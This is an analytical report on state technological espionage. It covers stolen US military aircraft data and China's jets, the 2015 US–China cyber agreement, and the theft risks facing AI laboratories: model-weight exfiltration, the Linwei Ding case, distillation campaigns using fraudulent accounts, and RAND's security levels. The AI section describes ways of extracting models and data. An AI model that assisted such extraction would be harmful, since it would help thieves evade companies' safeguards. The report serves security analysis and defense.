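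The last premise concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced people and teams have but documents do not fully record. Gilli and Gilli quote former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his coauthors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." An engineer with 30 years' experience may see that one design will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so one who defected could pass on only a small part of what the group knew.

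The United States once lost such knowledge itself. In the 1990s and 2000s it tried to make a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, which it had last produced in the 1980s, but few records of the process survived and almost all the experts had left. By Gilli and Gilli's account, it took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

Fogbank is good evidence that experience matters, but it is a poor analogy for the theft of well-documented work because few records of how to make it were left. Contractors write down a lot of what they learn. The stolen presentation on the F-22's missile launcher, for example, was training material, and test reports record part of what a team learned by trial and error. Stolen files therefore contain some practical know-how, particularly about single components, but much less about how to make 300,000 parts work together.

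### From battleships to stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli compare China with Imperial Germany. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a fast battleship, armed mainly with big guns, which made older battleships obsolete. Germany had been building warships seriously for little more than a decade, and its navy at first ignored intelligence about the new design. Germany still caught up within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shots hit, compared with 2.45 percent of British shots.

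China began work on a fighter similar to the F-22 in the late 1990s but did not commission the J-20 until 2017. According to Gilli and Gilli, the aircraft still had weak engines, problems with its flight-control software, and features on its sides and rear that made it easier to detect. Anonymous Chinese sources admitted that China had rushed it into service.

Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, objected to the comparison in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) because Dreadnought combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. He thought precision-guided weapons would be a better modern counterpart to the battleship, and China seems to have mastered those more easily than stealth. He added that cruise and ballistic missiles are within reach of many industrial countries. This matters for the thefts described earlier because the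 Defense Science Board's list of compromised American designs includes several missiles.

Farley added that export controls and patents may also hold China back, and that the legal arms trade may spread technology more effectively than hacking. A country's lack of absorptive capacity is a smaller obstacle if it can buy the machine tools it needs but cannot make.

He had also noted that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth has spread strikingly slowly, given that the science behind it dates from the nineteenth century. This answers his point about stealth but not the one about missiles. Gilli and Gilli had also disputed Michael Horowitz's warning that militaries might soon reverse-engineer each other's systems quickly. Horowitz, Pasandideh and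 colleagues (2019) took up that argument in *Correspondence*, in the journal that had published Gilli and Gilli's article.

The J-20 may also be a poorer test of how much stolen data helps than Gilli and Gilli assume. They write that hackers gained access to some 50 terabytes containing the designs of American stealth fighters, but that total includes much besides weapons data. The Defense Science Board's list includes the F-35 but not the F-22, and the best documented theft of F-22 data is the presentation on its missile launcher. If China never had most of the F-22's design, the J-20's faults are weak evidence of how much the full design would have helped.

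Their cost comparison contains a mistake. They price a J-20 at $100 million to $120 million and an F-22 at $143 million, and conclude that China gained an advantage of 14 to 20 percent. Those prices give 16 to 30 percent. Neither range measures what theft saved, because wages and the number of aircraft built also affect the price, which may exclude research costs.

Comparing development times is more useful but also inconclusive. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about 20 years from project start to service, which suggests that China found no great shortcut. However, China's experience of building combat aircraft was largely limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, while American companies had already built a stealth aircraft. For a country starting that far behind, 20 years might be quick. There is no J-20 program without stolen data to compare against, so the time saved can't be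 measured directly.

### Did the thefts come early enough?

Data stolen after a prototype has flown cannot have shaped that prototype. Engineers settle an aircraft's basic layout years before its first flight, so data stolen shortly before that flight can have influenced only details. The table compares the dates of the Chinese aircraft's first flights with those of the best documented thefts of data on their American counterparts.

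| Chinese aircraft | First flight | Documented theft | What the data could have influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-20 | January 2011 | F-22 launcher pictures, sent April 2010 | Weapons bay, mainly on later aircraft |
| J-31 | October 2012 | F-35 design data, reportedly 2007 | Layout and many details |
| J-31 | October 2012 | F-35 flight test plan, emailed by Su in May 2012 | Flight testing |
| Y-20 | January 2013 | C-17 file lists and some files, by early February 2010 | Parts and ground tests, probably not the layout |

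The J-20's basic design can't have come from the F-22 pictures that reached Su, because its designers had already been at work for about a decade and the first aircraft flew only nine months later. The 2007 F-35 theft could have helped with details such as how the aircraft handles radar waves and heat, but probably not with its overall shape.

The F-35 data was stolen about five years before the J-31 first flew, early enough to influence its design. The J-35, the J-31's carrier-based successor, did not fly until 2021, which gave the designers another nine years to use whatever China had. Su sent the F-35 test plan too late to affect the design of the first J-31, but such a plan is most useful once an aircraft has started to fly. Nobody has publicly shown that the engineers who designed or tested these aircraft received the files.

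The Y-20 is the most plausible case of stolen data saving development time. A transport does not need stealth or supersonic engines, so China's industry was better able to use the stolen data. Su picked out C-17 test reports three years before the Y-20's first flight, when its designers would have been working on structures and planning ground tests. The resemblance between the two aircraft is weak evidence of copying, because an older Russian transport, the Il-76, has the same basic layout of high wings, four engines and a T-shaped tail.

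These are the earliest publicly known dates, but the thefts may have begun sooner. An undetected intruder in 2004 could have influenced the J-20 far more than the hackers who were caught.

### Engines, the hard case

Fighter engines are difficult to copy even from complete drawings. A difference of a tenth of a millimeter in the gap around a spinning part can affect performance, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced engines. China has long wanted to join them. CSIS's *Powering Proliferation* traces China's effort back to British sales of engine technology in the 1970s, followed by Russian help after the Soviet collapse, and describes the results as mixed.

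Gilli and Gilli report that China spent about $22 billion on a domestic engine for its combat aircraft from 2010 to 2015. The engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and in 2018 an anonymous source said engineers still had not found the main cause of its problems. The early J-20s used Russian engines, which could not keep the aircraft flying faster than sound without burning extra fuel in the exhaust and could not steer it by turning their thrust. China then fitted an older domestic engine with the same limitations. At an air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display had Russian engines again.

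China had similar trouble with engines for the J-11, its version of a Russian fighter it had been licensed to build. At one point, the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the Russian original. China had the aircraft, Russian instructors and some of the machinery, so a lack of documents was probably not the main problem.

The struggle with engines supports Gilli and Gilli's argument about absorptive capacity, but another possible explanation is that hackers never obtained the data that mattered most. The Defense Science Board's list includes a helicopter engine and digital engine controls, and the NSA slides mention a method of cooling the F-35's exhaust. Engineers could not learn from any of these how to make a fighter engine's turbine blades survive extreme heat. To tell the two explanations apart, investigators would need to know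 what the engine makers lost.

China also did its own research on these problems. ISIC's *China’s Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) describes Chinese institutes that reported using a laser to build up a "blisk" from titanium alloy. A blisk combines an engine's blades and the disk they sit on in a single piece, which reduces weight. Such work could make stolen engine data more useful, because engineers who already understand a problem can learn more from someone else's solution.

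Gilli and Gilli's evidence ends in early 2019, and China has made progress since. It showed J-20s with domestic engines at an air show in 2021, and in 2025 its navy released footage of the J-35 taking off from an aircraft carrier by catapult. These events make the failures of 2015 to 2018 look more like a delay than a permanent barrier, though they do not show that the engines match American ones in power or reliability. Gilli and Gilli claimed only that China could not catch up cheaply and quickly, not that it was bound to fail.

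### What East German spies achieved

The best measurement of what technological espionage is worth comes from the Cold War. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the records of the East German foreign intelligence service to study what East Germany gained from its informants in the West between 1970 and 1989. They linked the information in those records to the productivity gap between West and East Germany in each industrial sector (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017, working paper).

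They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and capital. The gap with the West narrowed more in sectors that received more stolen information, as expected if spying works. They estimate that by the end of the Cold War, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower without the spying. For example, if the East had reached 50 percent of the western level, it would have reached only about 43 percent without its spies.

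BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of an earlier version of the study for general readers, reports a different figure, that the average gap would have been 9.5 percent bigger. The two figures are not directly comparable because one describes the gap and the other the ratio, but the change still shows that the estimate depends on choices in the analysis. According to the summary, the results were similar when the economists used output per worker instead.

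Comparing sectors with each other avoids some of the guesswork in comparing two fighters. It cannot fully rule out that spies concentrated on sectors that were about to improve anyway, perhaps because the government was also investing in them.

Two of the findings are relevant to the thefts from defense contractors. First, most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. This is another reason not to judge a theft by how many terabytes were taken, and it makes Su's selection of useful C-17 files look more important. Second, the gains were larger in sectors where East Germany was already close to the western level, as the idea of absorptive capacity would predict.

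The 13.3 percent cannot be applied directly to weapons because it describes whole industries. An industry can benefit from many small improvements, while a fighter may be of little use until its engine, radar and software all work. East Germany also relied on human informants, who could choose documents and perhaps explain them. Its factories shared a language and an engineering tradition with their western rivals, which probably made the information easier to use. The study shows that large-scale theft can have a measurable economic effect, but not how much sooner a country can field a stealth fighter.

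### How many years did China save?

The boldest claim comes from the anonymous military official who said in 2013 that theft had saved China 25 years of research and development. If he meant the J-20, the program would have taken about 45 years instead of 20 without stolen data, which is hard to believe, especially since the jet's engines were still having problems in 2018. If he was adding up savings across many programs, 25 years could be far too low.

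The labor saved by stolen data is easier to estimate than the time cut from a weapons program's schedule, and the two are easily confused. Lockheed Martin spent about 60,000 hours on the F-35 flight test plan. If a Chinese team of 100 engineers, each working 2,000 hours a year, had needed the same number of hours to write its own, the stolen plan would have saved the team at most about four months. The aircraft would have been ready that much sooner only if everyone else on the program was waiting for the plan. Translating the plan and adapting it to a different aircraft would also have reduced the time saved.

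Stolen data quite plausibly saved rival programs months on particular tasks, especially for the Y-20 and for single components. It could also have saved several years on a whole aircraft, but the only public evidence for that is officials' general statements and a resemblance in shape. Small time savings could still add up if hackers stole useful files for hundreds of tasks.

Chinese design records would be the best evidence, because they could show when engineers made each major decision and whether they had American files at the time. The Pentagon's damage assessments might also help if they compare stolen documents with parts or software later found in Chinese weapons. Neither is public. There is even less evidence about countermeasures. A Chinese radar or decoy designed using stolen American data would not have to resemble any American system, and China would have good reason to hide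 it until a war.

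## What did the 2015 US–China agreement forbid, and did it hold?

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not hack companies to steal business secrets to benefit other companies. The agreement left both governments free to steal weapons designs for their own militaries, so it gave defense contractors little protection. By mid-2016 a security firm was finding far fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun more than a year before the agreement. In 2018 the United States accused China of breaking the agreement.

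### The wording and its conditions

The promise is a single sentence in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on Xi's state visit. Neither government would carry out or "knowingly support" the "cyber-enabled theft" of intellectual property, which includes trade secrets and other information that a business keeps confidential. The promise applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors."

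Suppose an army's hackers copy a missile design from a contractor and give it to the army's own engineers:

| Condition | What it requires | Does the missile theft meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-enabled theft | The thief gets the files by computer | Yes, though an employee who carried out paper copies would not |
| Intellectual property | Trade secrets or other confidential business information | Yes, because the design is confidential and valuable to its owner |
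| Government role | A government conducts the theft or knowingly supports it | Yes, because the hackers work for the army |
| Intent | Someone means to give companies a competitive advantage | No, because the army wants a better missile |

The agreement covers only thefts that meet all four conditions, so it doesn't cover this one. The theft would still be a crime under American law, as Su Bin's conviction for the C-17 thefts shows.

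The agreement banned cyber theft of intellectual property only when the intent was commercial, but summaries often leave out this condition. Obama (2015) included it in *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, saying that the ban covered theft "for commercial advantage". Xi, speaking through an interpreter, said that neither government would engage in online theft of intellectual property, without mentioning this limit. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for Congress by Rennack and Theohary, also omits it from its list of main points. Taken literally, Xi's version would also forbid stealing missile designs, but he was probably shortening the agreed text.

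The two governments also promised to set up a hotline, hold ministerial talks twice a year and help each other investigate cybercrime. China's MSS was to take part in the talks, as were the FBI and other US intelligence agencies. The fact sheet does not provide for inspections or penalties.

According to Obama, Xi said he could not guarantee the behavior of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but it makes the word "knowingly" in the agreement important, because a government that buys from private hackers can claim not to have known how they got the files. Obama said he could still sanction people and companies that hacked American firms, including for past attacks.

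### Is military spying more acceptable than commercial theft?

The United States maintains that governments have always spied on foreign militaries to protect themselves, but that stealing from a company to help its competitor is cheating. Obama said the United States did not engage in economic espionage "for commercial gain". When US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, Attorney General Eric Holder said such thefts undermined fair competition.

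Another argument for the narrower ban is practical, that it had a better chance of lasting. The United States would not have given up spying on Chinese weapons, and China would not have believed a promise to do so. The United States could also keep prosecuting people who stole from its contractors, because accepting that rivals will spy does not oblige a government to tolerate the spies it catches.

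Military and commercial theft can be hard to tell apart because the same companies often build both military and civil goods. AVIC, the state-owned group that makes China's Y-20 military transport, also makes civil aircraft, and Boeing makes both airliners and military planes. A stolen method for making a lighter wing could help with either. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the security firm that then owned Mandiant, describes a "gray area" of data, such as navigation technology, that could serve military and economic ends equally. FireEye concluded that outsiders often cannot classify a theft without seeing how the thief uses the data.

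Another objection is that the distinction favors the United States. In 2015 American companies led in many industries, so they had more secrets to lose than to gain. The agreement also did not restrict America's large military spying operation. In May 2014, China's state-run Global Times had accused the United States of "hypocrisy and arrogance," citing Edward Snowden's leaks about American hacking.

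The rule favored the United States, but that does not make it a bad rule, since it also benefits Chinese companies that develop their own valuable technology. The objection about companies that do both military and commercial work is more serious, because that mix makes the agreement hard to apply even if both governments are sincere.

### A stolen transport aircraft design

Suppose hackers steal the design of a transport aircraft and sell it to a state-owned arms maker, much as Su and his partners hoped to profit from the C-17 files. This is clearly cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property. Whether the agreement forbids it depends on who was behind the theft and what they wanted:

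| Circumstances | Does the agreement forbid the theft? |
|---|---|
| Officers steal the design on orders, so that the arms maker can build transports for the air force | No, because the aim is military |
| Officers steal it on orders, so that the arms maker can sell a civil freighter abroad | Yes |
| Officers steal it in secret from their superiors and keep the money | Probably not, unless officers acting for themselves count as the government |
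| Private hackers steal it, and only the arms maker knows | Unclear, because the text does not say whether a state-owned company counts as the government |

The hackers' wish to make money does not settle whether a theft meets the condition, which concerns an advantage for companies. An arms maker might also build an air force transport first and use what it learned on a civil aircraft ten years later, which would make it very hard to prove what anyone intended at the time of the theft.

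All four thefts could look identical to Boeing. To tell them apart, investigators would need the buyer's records or messages between the people involved, which they rarely get.

### What did FireEye count?

FireEye studied 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it identified 262 successful break-ins by these groups, 182 at American organizations and 80 in 25 other countries. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye's monthly chart shows active intrusions, so one that lasted several months probably appears several times.

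FCW also compares the 13 groups that broke into companies from September 2015 to June 2016 with the 60 to 70 that FireEye tracked in 2013. This comparison exaggerates the decline, because the 13 include only groups that got into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. FireEye saw other groups attacking targets in Russia and the Asia-Pacific during the same months.

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. But a senior US official would not yet say that China was complying fully, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

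If the agreement had caused the fall, commercial theft should have dropped while military spying continued. FireEye's count cannot show whether this happened, because it does not separate the two and includes break-ins at government bodies as well as companies.

Several intrusions after the agreement look like military spying:

- In September and October 2015 a group planted a hidden way back into a US aerospace company's network and collected passwords. FireEye did not see any data leave.
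- By early 2016 a group had prepared to copy files from a European consulting company about technology used in American military projects.
- From March to May 2016 a group broke into a US government services company, apparently looking for information on military projects.

Another group kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools. These attacks look more like commercial theft, but FireEye does not report what the hackers took or whether a government directed them.

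### Why did the intrusions fall?

The agreement came too late to have started the decline, which began in mid-2014. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit in September 2015, and suggested that China might have wanted to avoid bad publicity. The agreement may have helped keep the numbers low afterwards.

American pressure fits the timing better. The charges against the five officers in May 2014 were the first the United States had brought against foreign government personnel for commercial hacking. Su's indictment followed in August. Obama authorized sanctions against hackers in April 2015, and newspapers reported in the weeks before Xi's visit that the US administration was preparing to use them against China. The sanctions threat came too late to explain a fall that began in 2014, but it may help explain why China signed. NDTV reported that FireEye's Kevin Mandia thought several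 causes, including the threat, had "all contributed to a positive result".

Xi was also tightening his control of the military. He put himself in charge of a new body for internet policy in February 2014 and cracked down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Officers who hacked foreign companies and sold what they stole would have had good reason to stop. The main reorganization of the military's hacking units came on December 31, 2015, after much of the decline, so it can explain at most the later part.

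Some hackers may simply have become harder to catch. After researchers exposed one group's favorite tool in late 2014, the group switched to replacements, some of them designed to avoid detection. Another group apparently stopped attacking American organizations but used computers in the United States to break into targets in Taiwan, India and Japan.

Slow discovery probably makes the fall look steeper than it was. Intruders often go unnoticed for months, so a count published in June 2016 would leave out many intrusions still under way. It would leave out far fewer from late 2014, because investigators had had about 18 months to find them.

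The early decline was probably real. American pressure and Xi's crackdown are more likely causes than the agreement. FireEye credited both, along with public exposure of the hackers, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The American accusations of 2018

In a March 2018 memorandum published in the Federal Register (2018), President Donald Trump's administration complained about Chinese hacking and said the thefts served China's "military modernization, and economic development." If so, the 2015 agreement did not cover part of what the administration complained about.

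A report by the US Trade Representative that month, quoted by Asia Times, said the US government had evidence that Chinese state-owned companies could formally request hacked information, give feedback on it and receive it through a classified communication system. Such a system would be strong evidence of commercial intent.

But one of the report's examples could not have violated the 2015 agreement, because it dates from January 2011. The Chinese military's electronic spying department was then taking data from Westinghouse, an American nuclear company that was making agreements with SNPTC, a Chinese state-owned nuclear company.

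The United States accused China of breaching the agreement on December 20, 2018, when it charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* describes them as members of a hacking group called APT10. Prosecutors alleged that they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the ministry's bureau there.

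According to the indictment, the group began breaking into managed service providers, firms that run other companies' computer systems, in about 2014. The hackers stole administrators' passwords there and used them to enter clients' networks, so a single break-in could give them access to many companies. They moved a client's data through other computers belonging to the provider or its clients before sending it out. The victims were in at least 12 countries and included a bank, a mining company, a biotechnology company and a drilling company.

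In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said this activity violated the 2015 commitment. As evidence of commercial intent, he noted that many recent targets of Chinese hackers worked in the ten industries that China's "Made in China 2025" plan promoted. The choice of victims is probably better evidence, since a mining company has few secrets that an army would want. But the Justice Department's summary does not name any Chinese company that received the files or date the individual thefts, some of which may have happened before September 2015.

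Other parts of the indictment concern spying that the agreement did not cover or that began long before it. In a separate campaign that started around 2006, APT10 allegedly stole data from seven aviation, space and satellite companies and from two NASA centers. Prosecutors also accused the group of taking personal details of more than 100,000 Navy personnel, but such details are not business secrets.

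The defendants were not in custody when Rosenstein spoke, so no court had tested the charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Documents and Resources Related to December 20, 2018 Press Conference* (2018) lists statements about the case from Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Finland, Sweden and Denmark. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations as fabricated. It had responded similarly in 2013, when a spokesman called Mandiant's accusations against the Chinese military "irresponsible and unprofessional".

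### China's accusations against the United States

In August 2025 the Cyber Security Association of China, which FireEye says Xi established in 2016, accused US intelligence agencies of breaking into two Chinese military companies. It said that from July 2022 to July 2023 the hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's email software to control one company's mail server and read the messages of 11 people, including senior managers. From July to November 2024, it said, hackers broke into the other company, which worked on communications and satellite internet, and took control of more than 300 devices.

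The association described the hackers' methods and listed countries through which they had routed their attacks. These details may help show that intrusions happened, but, as in the Titan Rain case, the route of an attack does not identify who was behind it. The accusations are plausible, since the United States does spy on foreign militaries and its NSA reportedly got into a machine used by Chinese hackers in 2009. Even if they are true, they do not show a breach of the 2015 agreement, which did not forbid reading a missile maker's email to learn about its missiles.

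### Does the promise still have any force?

The promise has no expiry date, and neither government appears to have publicly withdrawn it. It is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and no court or outside body can enforce it. American prosecutors can charge hackers without it under US criminal law, as they did again in 2020 and 2021 with people linked to the MSS.

The agreement is now useful only in diplomacy, where the United States can accuse China of commercial theft by citing a rule that Xi accepted in public, as Rosenstein did in 2018. Even this may not work when the victim is a defense contractor, because the thief can say that the files were for the army, which the agreement did not forbid.

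## What do these cases imply for AI laboratories?

AI laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, share several weaknesses with defense contractors. They depend on suppliers, keep valuable know-how on ordinary networks and mostly judge their own security. A thief could also use their secrets sooner than a contractor's. Anyone with enough suitable computers can run a model from its weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how it behaves, without building a factory. There seems to be no public case of a state stealing a leading model's weights, but a theft may have gone undetected, since some contractors took years to discover their intruders.

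### Weights, methods and plans

Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, whereas engineers with complete drawings of a fighter still need years to build one. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model, by contrast, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes and generates. At half a cent, $1 million buys 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the way its parts fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

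Stolen training code and methods can help a thief build new models, whereas stolen weights provide a finished one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), argues that some methods are therefore worth more than any single model, though only to a thief with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers. Its example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A thief who had learned this technique before its publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model he trained afterwards. Absorptive capacity, which limited what China could do with stolen aircraft data, matters much more for methods than for weights.

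A company's plans include its research priorities, future products and the layout of its data centers. A rival could use them to decide what to work on, and a government could use them to decide which chips to buy.

| What the thief takes | Typical size | What the thief still needs | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | Gigabytes or more | Factories, materials and experienced engineers | Often decades |
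| Model weights | About a terabyte or more | Computers to run the model | Months, for most uses |
| Training methods | From a sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Far more computers, plus data and researchers | Weeks to years |
| Plans | A few pages | The means to act on them | Until the company carries them out |

### Can a thief move a terabyte?

A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make it up, occupies one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) if each parameter takes one byte, or two terabytes if each takes two. The smaller size is about 1.6 times the 614 gigabytes that hackers took from the Navy's undersea warfare contractor in 2018. State hackers have moved similar amounts of data before, so size alone would not protect the parameters.

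The size of a model's weights rules out very slow thefts. The hackers at QinetiQ took an average of about 80 megabytes a day, and at that rate they would need about 34 years to copy a terabyte. For this reason, RAND proposes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights.

Some experts RAND interviewed thought these limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both could be right, because a limit that works well for a small service may do little for a large one. Suppose a service sends its users 10 billion tokens a day at four bytes each, or 40 gigabytes. An intruder who could hide stolen data in 1 percent of that traffic would need 2,500 days to send out a terabyte. If the service grew to a trillion tokens a day, the intruder would need only 25 days.

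Companies cannot protect methods this way. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

### What limits the value of stolen weights

Stolen model weights are useless without computers to run them. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. With a sixteenth of the computing power, China could run about a sixteenth as many copies of a model, and only by taking chips away from other work. That would make it much harder to offer the model to millions of customers, but would matter far less to an intelligence agency that wanted a few hundred copies.

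A thief also misses the owner's later corrections and improvements unless he breaks in again, and the stolen model's advantage shrinks as rivals catch up. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models perform about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Stealing the best American model on the day of its release would therefore gain China at most about six and a half months, and stealing it four months later would gain at most about two and a half. An unreleased model would be worth more because the thief would get it even earlier.

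Old models also become easier to match. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continued, a would-be thief who instead waited two years could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power.

Stolen model weights can remain useful to a thief even after better models appear. The thief can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, so one that is good at hacking remains dangerous. He can also search it privately for weaknesses while the owner's customers still rely on it, much as an air force can benefit from knowing where an opponent's stealth fighter is easiest to detect.

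### The Linwei Ding case

The best documented theft from an AI company was by an employee and involved no hacking. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They are more like weapon blueprints than model weights, because a company would need to make or buy a great deal of hardware to use them.

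As in the C-17 case, the counts differ. Prosecutors mentioned more than 500 files at trial and more than 1,000 in an expanded indictment. They also mentioned more than 2,000 pages.

Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a young Chinese company offered Ding the job of chief technology officer a few months after he started copying files. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. A document he circulated that November said the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used Ding's badge at Google so that he would seem to be in the office.

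In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20. Those counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this for May 2022 to April 2023. Ding applied to a government-backed talent program in China only in late 2023, after he had copied the files.

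On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months but far less than Su Bin's 46 months. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On October 19, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese startup investor MiraclePlus and three linked firms. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

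For now, Ding stands convicted of stealing trade secrets but not of espionage. Because he had authorized access to Google's network, his case is closer to that of Dongfan Chung, the Boeing engineer, than to the intrusions at defense contractors.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. It can use distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers to many questions and training a weaker model on them. Researchers use the technique legitimately, but American companies forbid rivals from using their models for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had sent Claude millions of queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*. Even 10 million queries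 would average only about 417 per account, which could pass for ordinary use.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, partly through proxy services that hide where requests come from.

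In an advisory, which is not a court finding, the agencies described this as a violation of the American companies' terms of use. They said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered them. Distillation is also not an intrusion in the ordinary sense, because the rival uses a service open to customers, though often under a false identity.

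It is hard to say how much the Chinese companies gained. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said it had saved them considerable time and money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to improvements in its algorithms, including distillation. Both explanations can be true, since a company needs capable engineers to turn another model's answers into a good model of its own.

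### Hacking and leaks

Chinese hackers have also targeted proprietary AI research and models, according to Google research from September 2026 cited by Infosecurity Magazine. Their targets included AI companies and organizations that use AI in fields such as government, health care and the military. The magazine also reports Proofpoint's finding that a group aligned with China had tried since at least April 2025 to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. Those specialists are unlikely to have model weights, but they may know what companies and governments are planning.

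Whole models have leaked before, and nobody could retrieve the copies. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. It does not attribute either leak to a foreign government.

### How far the contractor cases apply

The theft from RSA exposed Lockheed Martin, and AI companies also depend on suppliers, including cloud providers, chip makers and free software developers. But most of an AI company's suppliers never need the model's weights, whereas a machine shop needs the drawing to make an aircraft part. The company can therefore keep the weights on a few closely monitored servers, unless it lets customers run the model on their own machines.

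**Staff.** The fake recruiters who approached aerospace engineers could just as easily write to AI researchers. The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study thought that spies at every skill level could plausibly get secrets from people. The damage could be greater than at a contractor, because one engineer knows only a small part of a fighter jet, while one researcher may be able to explain an important training method. Much know-how also moves lawfully when people change jobs, which no security program can stop.

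Hackers usually reached contractors' data on unclassified networks, and AI companies do most of their work on such networks too. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops but expected this to become rarer. However, the rules for contractors do not cover methods that an AI company develops with its own money.

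Contractors mostly assess their own security, and some have allegedly overstated it for years. AI companies also set and check many of their own standards. They have a stronger motive to assess themselves honestly, because the secrets are their own rather than the government's. But the False Claims Act, which can punish contractors for lying about their security, would not usually apply to an AI company that sells mainly to private customers.

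State hackers often go unnoticed for months, and a thief with a model's weights could use them from the first day. An AI company cannot change a stolen copy the way the Navy could change its codes after the 2018 theft. But the company may have a better chance of catching the theft in progress, because a terabyte leaving a few servers is easier to notice than documents leaving thousands of laptops.

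### RAND's five security levels

Many discussions of AI companies' security use a scale that RAND published in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They then defined five levels by the attacker that each should withstand:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
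| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and dishonest insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, far stricter isolation |
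| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers |

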